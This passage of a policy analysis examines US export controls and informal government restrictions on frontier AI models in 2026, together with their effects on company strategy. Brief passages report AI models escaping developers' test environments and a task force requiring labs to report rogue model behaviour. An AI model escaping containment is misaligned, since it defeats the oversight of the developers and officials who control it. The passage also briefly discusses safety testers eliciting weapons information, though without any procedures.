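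Michael was sceptical of companies that ask for regulation. He said they were asking the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals would not do it first. Some companies may well have that motive, but the danger could be real either way.

### Agencies that want different things

The NSA has conflicting interests. It should warn people about weak encryption to protect American communications, but it may prefer that nobody else knows about the weaknesses so that it can read foreign communications. On December 2 it warned people and urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. But the *Times* also reported that the NSA had spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and had closely guarded the results.

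The agencies also described the danger differently that day. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in one notice. But it said there was no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend their networks. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be true, since a weakness can matter greatly for secrets that must be kept for 20 years but very little for tomorrow's bank payments. Still, the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how worried to be.

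The Pentagon's leaders wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use and were prepared to stop using its models if it refused. The NSA, although part of the same department, obtained exceptions so it could keep using Mythos.

Agencies also compete over who should judge new models. The June executive order authorized the NSA's director to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA, the White House cyber office and others. CAISI had already built relationships with the leading laboratories. Also in June, senators praised its work in the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) and cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had reined CAISI in as national security concerns grew. VandeHei sides with the NSA, arguing that no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis.

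White House offices can act without the NSA taking the lead. The national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The NSA would still need the Commerce or State Department to issue its cryptography proposals as export rules.

Much of the NSA's influence may be out of public view. VandeHei describes its scrutiny of unreleased models as in some ways "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he doesn't name. If he is right, the government has been privately deciding which new models can be released, even though the June order ruled out formal, compulsory licensing or approval.

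### Security reasons against controls

The agencies' own work depends on commercial models. When the June order took Mythos 5 away from some NSA staff, they could not simply switch to a government equivalent. The government could avoid a repeat by exempting its own agencies from the start. But protecting the quality of future models, which the NSA would eventually use too, would be harder if a control kept foreign engineers from working on them.

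Allies would lose defensive tools as well. Defense One (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure. The Five Eyes warning told executives to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defenses. A control that barred a British electricity company from the best American model would make that advice harder to follow. It might also endanger American secrets held on allied governments' networks.

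Defenders need time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. The signatories of an industry letter in August expected more AI-assisted attacks, but said that advances in AI were already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). For example, Anthropic published its attack on HAWK while HAWK was still only a candidate for wide use, so cryptographers could reconsider it before banks and governments depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued, in a comment that Willison (2026) published the next day, that this was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old encryption and choosing new standards.

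Green's argument is strongest for algorithms that few people use yet. Publishing an attack on an algorithm that protects millions of systems would help attackers until all those systems had changed algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI recognised this difference when they withheld their methods for attacking encryption in current use. Researchers can delay publishing an attack without pausing their search for weaknesses.

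The United States also cannot stop the research elsewhere. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which suggests another capable laboratory could find them too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

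On those figures, the pause would have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. That estimate is probably too simple, because the lead in code-breaking may differ from the lead in general ability, and Chinese laboratories may be putting less effort into code-breaking. The NSA could also reply that American laboratories are a likely source of the first working attack, whether they publish it or spies steal it, so even a short delay gives people time to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027. Organisations that take longer would still be exposed if a foreign laboratory found the same weaknesses in the meantime.

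## How likely are such controls, and what form would they take?

The US government will probably keep controlling AI models mainly through private requests, with export orders as a fallback for companies that refuse. It has used both methods since June 2026, and both are quick to apply and easy to reverse. A published rule on model weights or a new law is possible in 2027, especially if someone steals a model or uses one in a serious attack. The State Department is unlikely to put general-purpose models on the munitions list, though it might list a specialised one.

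### From a phone call to a secrecy order

Officials could restrict an AI model in at least seven ways. The table runs roughly from the least to the most binding in law.

| Form | Who can impose it | Speed | Can a court review it? | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Any agency or White House office | Hours | Rarely, since there may be no formal decision to challenge | GPT-5.6 in June 2026; reportedly the cryptography pause |
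| Voluntary framework | The President, through agencies | Two months in 2026 | Hardly; the June order creates no enforceable rights | Reportedly finished in August 2026, but unpublished |
| Is-informed letter | BIS | The same day | On narrow grounds, and judges usually defer | Two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Published EAR control | BIS, usually with other agencies | Often months to draft, but can bind at once | As for a letter | Chips since 2022; model weights in 2025, never enforced |
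| Statute | Congress and the President, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months to years | Yes, on constitutional grounds | No federal statute specifically on exports of AI models |
| Munitions-list entry | State, with Defense's agreement | Weeks or months, with no duty to take comments | Not the listing itself, apart from constitutional claims | AI built for listed weapons, but no general-purpose model |
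| Classification or secrecy order | Agencies with classification powers; the Patent Office, at a defense agency's request | Immediate for the government's own information; slower for patents | A ban on private publication would face close review | No publicly confirmed use on a leading general-purpose model |

A control's legal force is a poor predictor of its practical effect. The request about GPT-5.6 was not binding, but it kept the model from the public for almost two weeks. Commerce never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, a binding regulation that Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* described as a global licensing regime for closed models and advanced chips.

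Classification is the most restrictive form but fits private research badly. Officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which leaves out most of what an AI company discovers with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear-weapons information. The government can impose a secrecy order on an invention only if someone applies for a patent, so a company can avoid the order by not applying. Judges let the government block publication in advance only in narrow circumstances. Classification would work best on research that a company does under a government contract.

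### The executive order of June 2

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to attend. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump signed a new version privately on June 2. BGR calls it "scaled-back", but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two drafts as nearly identical.

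The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities and then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would make that decision after consulting other officials.

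Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development would count as covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

Suppose a company finishes a covered model on March 1 and takes part. The NSA could examine the model until March 31, when the company could give it to a group of banks and electricity companies. The order sets no further wait before public release and imposes no penalty if the company declines to take part.

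The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several possible gaps in the framework. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the framework.

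Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for compulsory licensing, but they keep the powers Congress has given them elsewhere, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce could therefore put export controls on Anthropic ten days later under the Export Control Reform Act without contradicting the wording of section 3(c).

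A company could not enforce the disclaimer in court, because section 5 also says the order creates no right enforceable against the government. Trump could replace the order with a new one, just as he rescinded President Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

### GPT-5.6

The government's new interest in releases next affected OpenAI. At officials' request, the company released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only about 20 partners, whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned an open launch and was working with officials to get there quickly.

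On July 8, the day before the public launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", though a White House official said OpenAI had not needed permission.

Officials were already asking for more than the President's order had set out three weeks earlier. The order described a voluntary framework, which did not yet exist, that would give the government a period of access to a model before trusted partners received it. Officials had instead asked OpenAI to withhold the model from everyone else after the partners had it.

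Commentators had wondered since June 12 whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the restriction on OpenAI answered the question. The restriction suggests at least that officials were willing to delay a company they were on good terms with. They still treated OpenAI far more gently, since it negotiated over a launch while Anthropic lost a product that people were already using.

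### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

In the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A start-up cannot plan a release date if it doesn't know whether the framework will cover its next model. If only the largest laboratories have seen the terms, they have an advantage over everyone else.

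The question about foreign governments is the most relevant to export control. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its release. If the framework bars such tests or requires the US government's consent to them, it already contains an ITAR-style control that no agency has published.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the group behind the framework as led by the NSA. The order gave the work to three departments, but the NSA's director decides where to set the threshold, which is the most important decision.

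### Is it licensing?

The fullest argument that the government already licenses AI models in practice is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But he argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, as a licensing authority would. He doubts that OpenAI agreed to its restrictions voluntarily, because it did so two weeks after the government took Anthropic's models off the market.

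Conner also worries about favouritism. With no published rules, he writes, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. He offers this as a hypothetical and has no evidence that it has happened.

Others reached similar conclusions from different starting points. When Trump signed the order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, predicted that the programme would work as involuntary licensing. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases followed within the month, which makes the argument more persuasive than one fitted to the events afterwards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the model was released.

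One argument against calling the June order licensing is that its text includes no application, written decision or penalty for going ahead without permission, as an ordinary licensing law would. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) points out that developers have no duty to submit models, and concludes that the government's leverage "rests on incentives and partnership rather than compulsion". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* similarly describes the administration as governing AI through security programmes and government purchasing instead of a regulatory regime.

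These two readings of the order are accurate but incomplete, because they leave out the export controls. HSF Kramer, a law firm, considers the order and the controls together and concludes that a company takes a significant risk if it stays out of the "voluntary" review, because Commerce can impose controls at the last minute. BIS's head told Congress much the same when he said that companies now knew about the tools the bureau could use.

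For the largest laboratories, the system has therefore come close to licensing in practice, though it is not licensing in law. The public evidence for this consists mainly of two cases in one month. It would be much stronger if someone confirmed VandeHei's report that officials have since turned back several unnamed models. A clearer test would be if a company refused a request and released its model anyway. If Commerce then did nothing, the framework would look voluntary.

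Some companies might prefer an actual licence, because they could at least plan around a published rule. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reported that people in the industry were yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has officially called AI "Super Intelligence" since September 29. On October 4, Trump announced a task force under that name, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

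The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told laboratories to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120-day period began in mid-October, it ends in mid-February 2027.

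Neither export-control system gives a White House task force power to issue or refuse licences. Clayton would have to persuade Commerce to send a letter or State to list a model. But the task force gives officials one place from which to make requests, and a company is likely to take a request more seriously from people who can also recommend an export order. The task force could therefore make informal control more regular.

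The order that renamed AI may matter for export controls because it also calls for a legal definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that it gave the President's science adviser 60 days, or until late November, to draft one. Any rule or statute on AI models needs to define what it covers, and Congress or BIS could borrow this definition. But a definition broad enough for everything that agencies now call "SI" would be a bad basis for export control, since it could cover a spam filter as well as a model that finds unknown software flaws.

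Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that AI company leaders signed a separate accord around the time of the renaming order. The administration has repeatedly sought such agreements, which it can reach without Congress.

### Congress after January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access. Supporters will have to reintroduce it, but they can cite its 369–22 House vote as evidence that both parties want it.

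Several other proposals deal with testing or restricting models. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set out security testing for the most advanced models. Conner names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with dangerous models and the government's power over them. Testing laws like these would be ITAR-style controls only if Congress also restricted foreigners' access.

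Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House with well over 290 votes. A licensing law that only Democrats supported would fall far short of two-thirds. The new Congress is therefore more likely to extend export powers, on which the parties agree, than to set up a general licensing agency against the President's wishes.

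The new majority's committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena the unpublished framework without a new law, although the administration could resist by citing classified information or executive privilege. The June order relies on existing appropriations, and Congress could try to make future funding for the NSA's testing depend on publication of the procedure. Trump would have to sign that spending bill, but he would have a reason to because he would need the money.

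Democrats may not want to abolish the power Commerce used in June. Conner, one of its sharpest critics, accepts that a President may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, *INS v. Chadha*, Congress cannot cancel an executive action by its own vote alone. An override would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote, so court review would probably protect companies better.

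The threat of legislation can also change policy before any bill passes. In 1999 the Clinton administration loosened the encryption rules while a House bill was heading for a vote. This administration might likewise publish part of its framework to prevent a stricter law.

### What could make stricter controls more likely

Another incident could lead to another is-informed letter, but that depends largely on who caused the harm. If a foreign intelligence service used an American model to attack a power grid, officials would have an obvious reason to restrict foreign access. They would have less reason to do so if a model escaped from its developer's test environment, because the escape would be unrelated to its users' nationality.

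After AI models escaped in summer 2026, officials preferred private talks. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the White House's "ad-hoc" strategy. Companies were also offering ideas that would let them keep their federal contracts. So a serious incident does not automatically lead to export controls, and a company's willingness to cooperate may matter as much as the damage.

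The theft of a model would strengthen the case for a published control. Commerce could restore an entry for model weights, with security conditions for every company that held them. The rule would be meant to protect the next model, since it could not recover the stolen copy. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) already argues that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. In a memorandum of June 5, Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centers and models, and a theft would make it harder to leave such help voluntary.

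A court ruling could affect which controls officials use. If a judge held that using a model over the internet is not an export, BIS could no longer safely rely on letters to stop foreign use, and officials would have more reason to ask Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. They might also reconsider the munitions list, since courts cannot review a listing. If the government won, BIS could send such letters more easily.

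But the courts may not get a case soon. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and suggests that other companies may get faster and better results the same way. This is plausible, because a company can lose a lot of revenue while it waits for a judge, and the government can end a lawsuit by withdrawing its order. However, the advice rests largely on one dispute, which ended in 18 days.

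A deal with China would probably affect chips first, because the administration has changed its chip rules several times while dealing with Beijing. Trump could offer to relax a regulation or promise not to issue a new one, but he could not bargain away a statute as easily. A deal could also lead to stricter rules if both governments promised to keep certain dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, since each would need a way to control its own companies.

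### Why a munitions listing is less likely

The State Department will probably not list general-purpose models as munitions. A listing might still appeal to an official who wanted the strongest available control, because it is fast and protected from court review.

The government can already get much of what it wants by asking. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as continuing the administration's preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking. An informal request can apply to one company for two weeks, and officials don't have to explain publicly why a competitor didn't get one. A listing would normally apply to every model that met its description. The State Department would have to write that description, revise it as models improved, and notify Congress before removing a model from the list.

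The side effects would be much larger too. Because ITAR still applies to a listed part after it is built into another product, a German hospital whose software contained a copy of a listed model could need the State Department's permission before passing the software to another hospital. The developer would also need authorisation for its foreign engineers to work on the model. The Pentagon wants commercial companies to keep improving the models it buys, so its leaders might hesitate to give the agreement the State Department needs to list a model.

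Politics also favors informal control over a munitions listing. Trump rejected an early draft of an order when an adviser objected, and the version he signed disclaimed compulsory licensing. A munitions listing would clearly be licensing. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that opposes AI regulation in public while it shapes the industry through individual interventions, and informal control lets it keep doing both.

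These objections are weaker for a model that a company adapts for military hacking or codebreaking. Such a model would have fewer civilian customers, a smaller staff and a clearer military purpose, so the State Department could describe it narrowly on the munitions list without listing the general model. If the list does gain a new entry for AI, it will more likely cover a system of this kind than a chatbot.

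## How would such controls change a company's strategy?

ITAR-style controls would push an AI company to sort its staff and users by immigration status, show new models to officials early, and limit its best models to customers it can identify. Anthropic and OpenAI have already done some of this. Other changes, such as dividing research teams and requiring users to prove their citizenship, are still mostly recommendations from lawyers or predictions from analysts. Measures that make a model's weights harder to steal could also make it harder for outsiders to check what the model can do.

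### What Anthropic told investors

The fullest company disclosure on the subject is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before listing on Nasdaq. About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover business risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic told investors that its models may fall under the EAR and, in limited cases, ITAR. It warned that restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. According to Zhou's summary of the filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had voluntarily disclosed some noncompliance to the authorities and that third parties had got around its controls.

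Anthropic expected that such government measures could cause "significant reputational harm" however they ended, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). The article is a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw before Anthropic made it public.

Investors evidently thought the risk was worth taking. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever, and its share price jumped on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors might still have paid more without the risk.

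### Hiring and access to models

The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its two best models, and Commerce took 18 days to lift it fully. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at all American laboratories from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept that idea out of the June 2 executive order.

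Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). The government approved 219 people for H-1B work visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That figure is a poor estimate of how many foreign persons the company employs, because some of the 219 may have left or received green cards, and other employees may hold different visas.

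Export controls and visa rules could worsen each other's effects on foreign workers. The administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing a job. If it ended, a foreign engineer who lost a job because of an export order would have to leave at once unless they already had another employer lined up.

Companies that make weapons or advanced chips have employed foreigners under export controls for decades. They use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access controlled technology and how the company screens and records that access. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

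Just Security argues that AI laboratories should adopt these plans with one large change. A chip designer's plan records who opened which file, but a model might write a missile design when asked, even if it has none stored. A laboratory would therefore have to log what employees ask its internal models and what the models answer. Internal models need particular attention because they can be more capable than the public versions and, as Just Security notes, may lack the safeguards added before release.

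The proposed plan would also match checks on employees to the harm they could do:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Staff who query unreleased models, or test them for hacking or weapons abilities, would answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries.
- The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, much like someone with a security clearance.

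California law could hinder the stricter checks. If an employer hires an outside investigator, it must explain the inquiry to the employee, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. A company that suspects an employee of working for a foreign government may not want to reveal what it knows. In a June memorandum, President Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to help AI companies with vetting, so officials could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. The company would then rely on the government's advice about whom to trust, which might worry a laboratory that already fears targeted visa actions.

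Vetting does not remove the need for licences. The EAR have exceptions that let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, and ITAR's policy is to deny licences for them. According to Just Security, laboratories may have to keep some employees off work meant to extract weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for everything else.

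That would divide a research team far less than the June order did. A Chinese engineer who makes training more efficient could carry on as before but could not join the team testing for chemical weapons. A ban on using the model at all would deny an engineer a main tool of the job as well as access to a secret, and it would do more damage every year as AI does more of the work. Anthropic says its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, according to Nolan.

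Clearances would divide a company more sharply. If the NSA's reported proposals for cryptography became rules, a laboratory would probably need a separate team, made up almost entirely of US citizens, with its own computers and unpublished results. Researchers elsewhere in the company might then repeat the team's work without knowing it.

### What nationality checks are worth

Anthropic switched off its models for everyone in June because it could not tell which users were foreign persons. A hypothetical example shows how useful better information about its users would have been.

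Larch, a made-up laboratory, earns $10 billion a year. One model brings in 40 percent of that, or about $11 million a day, and foreign persons account for 45 percent of the model's revenue. The government then puts the model under export controls for 18 days, as long as Fable 5 was, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

| Larch's response | Calculation | Revenue lost |
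|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off for everyone | $4 billion × 18/365 | About $197 million |
| Block only foreign persons | 45 percent of $197 million | About $89 million |
| Difference | What reliable checks would have saved | About $108 million |

These figures could be too high, because some customers would switch to Larch's older models and others would already have paid for the month, or too low, because they leave out customers who never come back. Larch is also smaller than the leading laboratories; Anthropic earned more in the third quarter of 2026 than Larch does in a year.

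Whether Larch should build the checks depends on how many users they would drive away. Someone with a foreign passport may have a green card or refugee status and so not be a foreign person, which means Larch would also have to ask for immigration documents. If customers' dislike of these requests cut the model's revenue by 1 percent, Larch would lose $40 million a year. The threat of an 18-day order would justify that loss on its own only if Larch expected one about every three years.

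The answer would change if the controls lasted a year. Checks would then save Larch $2.2 billion, so even a 2 percent annual chance of such an order would justify the same $40 million. Larch could also let users prove their status voluntarily and promise those who did uninterrupted service if an order came. Law firms and banks might accept that offer, while casual users could ignore it.

Fortune (2026) quoted Ben Murphy, a scholar at the Institute for Progress think tank, as saying that demands for proof of citizenship were becoming "increasingly common across new technologies". Individual users would be the hardest to check. Larch's contracts with business customers could require them to keep foreign persons off the model.

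The customer would then have to control who can reach the model. After the June order, law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommended mapping which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates can reach a controlled model directly or indirectly. Indirect access is easy to miss. A company's sales software might automatically send every customer query to Anthropic's newest model, so a salesperson in Madrid could be using Fable without knowing it. The firm also advises clients to record when they cut access and which model they used instead.

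### Licensing 600 engineers

Larch also has 2,000 technical staff, 600 of whom (30 percent) are foreign persons. An order as broad as the June one, with no exemptions for employees, would require a licence for each of those 600 before they could work on the controlled model.

Each application for a deemed export licence covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach someone who should not have it. If lawyers and managers spent ten hours on each application, Larch would need 6,000 hours for all of them, about a year's work for three full-time employees. That would be a minor burden for a company of Larch's size.

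The wait would cost much more. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first authorisation takes a month or more, and employees can't do the controlled work until it arrives. One month for 600 people adds up to 50 person-years. Assuming each engineer costs $500,000 a year in salary and other expenses, Larch would pay $25 million for that time, although most of the engineers could do other work while they wait.

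If the wait delayed a new model, Larch would probably lose more than salaries. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose about 371 percent in one year, so a one-month delay could cost far more in sales than in wages.

A good technology control plan, if officials accepted it, would reduce the number of applications Larch had to file. Suppose only 60 of its 600 foreign engineers needed access to anything controlled. With 60 applications, a one-month wait for each would lose Larch five person-years of work instead of 50. Officials can also approve repeated transfers to a named person for several years, so Larch would not have to apply before each conversation. But if 20 of the 60 were Chinese citizens and the work fell under ITAR, Larch should expect refusals and move those 20 to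 other projects from the start.

### When to release a model, and to whom

Officials have already changed when companies release models. At their request, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's public release by almost two weeks, and Anthropic agreed in its settlement to give them early access to future models. A company can plan for a wait by finishing its safety tests sooner or by not announcing a release date until officials have seen the model. But because the 30-day review is voluntary and its terms are unpublished, the company cannot be sure how long the wait will last.

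Before the June order, Anthropic had split its product into Fable, for the public, and Mythos, for approved organisations. It wanted to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from most users, but the split also helped it restore Mythos before Fable.

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview, an even more restricted version, to roughly 200 organisations. Some of them kept access after the order, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites Bloomberg. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, confirmed that it kept access. The order named only the two newer models, which gives companies a reason to keep an older one available as a fallback.

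Anthropic went further with Mythos 5.1, which it launched on September 1 for approved partners. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, only selected US organisations could use it at first. An order restricting foreigners' access would affect a model sold this way much less, because it has fewer foreign users. Anthropic would still have to account for foreign employees at its American customers.

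A company could avoid the customer problem by keeping its strongest model for itself. Murphy warned after the June order that laboratories might keep more models in-house and become less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government. That reluctance has not appeared so far in the most important public case. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told officials about the encryption weaknesses they found later in the year, but they had more reason to do so than most companies because officials were already watching them.

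The first prediction is harder to test because laboratories also have other reasons to hold models back, such as safety and the cost of running them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. A company with that plan gains from a strong internal model even if it never sells it. But Larch would give up $4 billion a year by withholding its controlled model completely, far more than it would lose in an 18-day shutdown. A company is therefore more likely to delay a release by a few months than to withhold the model permanently. Keeping the model internal would not solve the staffing problem either, because foreign employees would still use it.

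### Offices, data centers and open weights

An American laboratory cannot easily escape controls by moving abroad. If Larch opened a London office, copying its best weights there would be an export. A new model developed in London might eventually fall outside some US rules, but Larch would first have to send over the research the model depended on. Larch's American chips would also remain under US control.

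French satellite makers could design an "ITAR-free" product because they already had their own engineers and factories. A foreign AI company is in a similar position, but an American one would have to rebuild much of itself to do the same. A more realistic response for an American company is to keep sensitive research in the United States and use foreign offices for sales, support and less sensitive work.

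Larch would face a similar choice about where to use data centers. It could keep its weights in Virginia and serve Europeans over the internet without exporting a copy. But some governments and banks want their data kept in their own country, and they might choose a European supplier that can promise this. Commerce no longer lists model weights as a controlled category, so Larch could normally put a copy in Ireland for now. But it would have to plan for an order that blocked the next copy or set security conditions for the Irish site.

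A laboratory that feared controls on its model would have an incentive to publish the weights, because the EAR generally exempt published information. Keeping the weights is safer, since the company can cut off a dangerous user, but it leaves the company more exposed to an order. BIS could try to stop a release with an is-informed letter, but only if it learned of the plan in time.

Few companies that make their money selling access to their models would give the best one away for this reason. Publishing makes more sense for a company that sells chips or cloud services, or for one trying to win customers from Chinese developers. American businesses increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheaper, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity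 List in 2025, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. Such a ban would have given American open-weight developers a better market at home.

### Government contracts, lobbying and lawsuits

The Pentagon has become less dependent on any single AI company. Fortune reported that the Pentagon wrote on X that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June. A company that hopes a military contract will protect it from controls will therefore have less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February.

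Military work could also bring a company under ITAR when its other work would not. A laboratory therefore has good reason to put weapons work in a separate unit with its own staff and records, so that the munitions rules don't reach its general model or the foreign engineers who built it. Commercial customers may also want protection. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract terms.

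Anthropic negotiated over the export order and got its models back in 18 days, but its court challenge to the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label has taken much longer. In August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. A divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

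The comparison favours negotiation, though the cases differ. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits on how the military could use its models, and the company held to those limits on principle. Commerce wanted the company to fix a technical weakness, which it could do. A company that could not accept a demand might have no choice but to sue.

Joint lobbying by many companies has had some success. The industry kept the ban on foreign staff out of the June order, and it helped persuade the White House to drop, at least for now, the sanctions and trade bans it was considering against Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* attributes the second account to the *New York Times*. In both cases companies acted before officials had decided. The security professionals' open letter against the June order came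 after the decision. It had more than 60 signatures within three days, according to The Stack, but Commerce took two more weeks to lift the controls.

### When a safety test is an export

Safety researchers often need to see the information that export controls are meant to restrict. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester asks it for help and studies the answers. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the questions, answers and reports may all be controlled, even if an American company runs the whole test in California.

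A Canadian tester at an American laboratory might ask an unreleased model how to produce ricin, a poison. If the answer contains unpublished production methods, showing it to the tester may be a deemed export to Canada. The EAR often requires no licence for this, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials. Showing the same answer to a Brazilian colleague might require one, because Brazil is not a member.

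If the model instead describes how to turn anthrax into a military weapon, the answer may fall under ITAR. The Canadian would then need the State Department's authorisation too, because ITAR's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out controlled information about biological agents. Even discussing the result could count as an export.

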